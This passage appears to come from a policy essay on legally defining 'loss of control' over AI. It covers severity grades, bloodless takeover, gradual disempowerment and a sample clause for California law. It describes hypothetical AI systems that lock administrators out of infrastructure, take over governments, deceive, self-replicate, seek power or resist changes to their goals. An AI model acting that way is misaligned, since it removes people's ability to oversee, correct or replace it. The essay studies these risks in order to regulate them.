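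- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these ended in extinction and eight fell into the middle grade. None was a deviation, so they concluded that researchers normally reserve the term "loss of control" for larger events.

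They placed the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion threshold that a US government risk assessment used in 2011 for a cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. The scale runs from $1 to $550 trillion, with

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62 and California's $1 billion threshold scores 61, so California separates small failures from large ones almost exactly where Stix and colleagues do. It has no equivalent of their upper boundary, which separates disasters people can eventually contain from those they never can.

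A legislature could use the grades to set companies' duties. It might require them to report a deviation and take precautions against a bounded loss of control, and ban them from releasing a model with a material risk of a strict one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how to detect loss of control from public information, adopts the three grades and shows that without them, a chatbot that gets around a safety rule technically counts as loss of control, just as a takeover does. A policy practitioner interviewed for that work called loss of control "poorly defined to date".

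However, the method has a serious flaw for this purpose. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so no event can score low on one and high on the other. If an AI system took over every government but kept the economy running, the measured cost might be close to zero, and the takeover would then count as a deviation even if nobody could ever reverse it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature".

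Their idea of persistence also differs from irreversibility. They illustrate it with stopping a row of dominoes partway, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. A disaster that ended within a day but caused irreparable damage would not be very persistent in this sense.

A legislature could keep the two dimensions but measure persistence by the time people would need to regain control. That might be a few hours for the database and generations for a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a category for harms that affect humanity for many generations, one step below those that affect almost all future generations. A judge could more easily predict the next few decades than the rest of history. With this measure, the definition could cover the bloodless takeover and permanent rule by a few, provided that severity includes the loss of self-government.

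### Losing the power to replace a government

A definition could include that loss directly by treating damage to people's ability to govern themselves, or to replace those in power, as a harm in itself. This would cover a bloodless takeover without any argument about property, and permanent rule by a few people even if their AI systems obey them.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that people would lose a check on their rulers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Officials also use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems do this work, a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A developer could test beforehand whether its model can direct a police force without officers, but it would be harder to predict whether anyone would use it that way.

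A statute that defines catastrophe as people losing control runs a considerable risk of covering ordinary politics. American voters cannot remove a federal judge, many central bankers have fixed terms so that politicians cannot easily dismiss them, and a party can win five fair elections in a row. "Control" is also a broad term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines it in terms of setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. On that definition, a driver who ends up at the wrong address because of a navigation app has arguably lost control. The statute would need to specify how much control people must lose, how many people must lose it, and for how long.

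Capability triggers avoid some of these problems because they apply before anyone has lost anything. They also cover a bloodless takeover and permanent rule by a few. But they restrict useful models, and they may miss a society that hands its decisions to many modestly capable systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a passage from the EU's Code that could serve as a starting list of risk sources, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Any list would need regular revision. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and incidents a law covers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when its members agree.

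Stix and colleagues think it is too early to rely on such a list because researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or how strong they would have to be. They recommend instead regulating where people use a system, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a law could forbid AI systems from giving orders to armed police unless a human officer can refuse them.

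That rule would apply in advance to weak and strong systems alike, so nobody would have to prove that a system had a hidden ability. It could prevent one step in gradual disempowerment and make permanent rule by a few harder to establish. It would also delay some harmless uses, such as automatically dispatching the nearest patrol car to a road accident. But it would bind the police force, whereas California's law places duties on the developer.

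### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines several of these options, on the assumption that California would extend "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a "lasting loss of human control".

> A lasting loss of human control is a condition in which most of the world's people no longer have any realistic way to change how AI systems govern them, replace whoever directs those systems, or take the decisions back. The condition must be more likely than not to last at least 25 years. It may result from one or more incidents, whether or not anyone dies, loses property or breaks a law. Delegating decisions to AI systems is not a loss of control while people keep a realistic way to reverse the delegation.

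The final sentence follows Sienicki and Sienicki, who argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have the right to make the important decisions, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The 25-year period, roughly one generation, is arbitrary.

The clause does not apply to the recoverable disaster, and it doesn't need to, because California's existing casualty threshold already covers it. More surprisingly, the clause does not apply to the extinction pandemic either, because AI systems never govern people in that scenario. The casualty threshold would therefore have to stay.

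The clause covers a bloodless takeover well, because it requires no proof of property loss and applies even if the system governs kindly. The difficulty is the phrase "most of the world's people". A system that took over China, India and the United States would govern about 3.2 billion people, or 40 percent of humanity, too few to meet the clause's threshold. A lower threshold would cover that takeover, but the lower it is, the closer the clause comes to covering an ordinary coup in one large country.

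Permanent rule by a few also fits, because the subjects cannot replace the people who direct the AI systems. But a court would have to predict how long the regime will last. If the subjects have the same chance *r* of overthrowing it each year, the probability that it survives for 25 years is

(1 − *r*)²⁵

The regime's chance of lasting 25 years is more than one half only if *r*, the yearly chance of revolution, is below about 2.7 percent. If *r* is 2 percent, the regime has a 60 percent chance of lasting that long and the clause applies, but if *r* is 4 percent, the chance is 36 percent and the clause doesn't apply. No historian could tell a 2 percent chance of revolution from a 4 percent chance, especially under a kind of regime that has never existed.

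The words "no longer have" are also a problem. Well over a billion people already live under governments they cannot vote out, and a defendant could argue that AI took nothing from them. Kulveit and colleagues give the best answer, which is that those people can still hope soldiers will refuse to shoot, and an automated army would end that hope. For that answer to work, a judge would have to accept that a revolt against a police state is a "realistic means". SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity would also remain a gap.

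In gradual disempowerment, the clause describes the outcome accurately but gives almost nobody a reason to prevent it. As under the EU's rules, each supplier can deny that its own model makes a material difference. Adding the words "alone or together with other models" would cover every company that sells a general-purpose model to a ministry, without specifying what any of them should do differently. The sentence on delegation weakens the incentive further. Under it, people have not lost control while they can still reverse the process, so a company can cite that possibility as a reason to carry on. The definition applies only after the process has become irreversible, when little can still be saved.

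### Institutions for a harm without a culprit

A better definition might not solve this problem, because it is hard to say who has done anything wrong. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes disempowerment that requires neither malice nor a sudden jump in AI capability. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to an AI system, so institutions cut it to save money. Each cut is a sensible saving, so a regulator would struggle to identify a violation. But as people make fewer decisions, they lose the ability to make them, and eventually they can no longer challenge the systems that replaced them.

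This is a strong argument for dealing with gradual disempowerment mainly through institutions and monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of work: measuring human influence, preventing AI systems from accumulating too much of it, strengthening people's control, and finding ways to keep whole economies and states in line with human interests. They would measure AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would also track what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Statisticians could collect these figures without deciding when a catastrophe has occurred or which company caused it.

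Monitoring alone is not enough. The 2022 act requires reports but does not require anyone to act on them. A law on gradual disempowerment would still need a definition that triggers a duty, but that definition could cover an early loss of capacity instead of a catastrophe.

In the earlier example, a ministry's staff, working for a week without AI, complete 90 of 100 tasks in 2027 and 60 in 2032. If the ministry runs the test every year and the decline is steady, they complete 84 in 2028 and 78 in 2029. A law that set a minimum of 80 would require the ministry to train or hire people in 2029, three years before the figure reached 60. The duty would fall on an organization that can address the problem, and no court would have to predict the next 25 years or put a value on humanity's potential. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary. The ministry might also practice only the tested tasks, so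 an outside body would have to choose them and change them every year.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government distributes AI-produced wealth to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A monitoring office could create a similar dependence if only its own AI systems understood the data. Like the ministries, it should therefore have to show that it can do its work for a week without AI.
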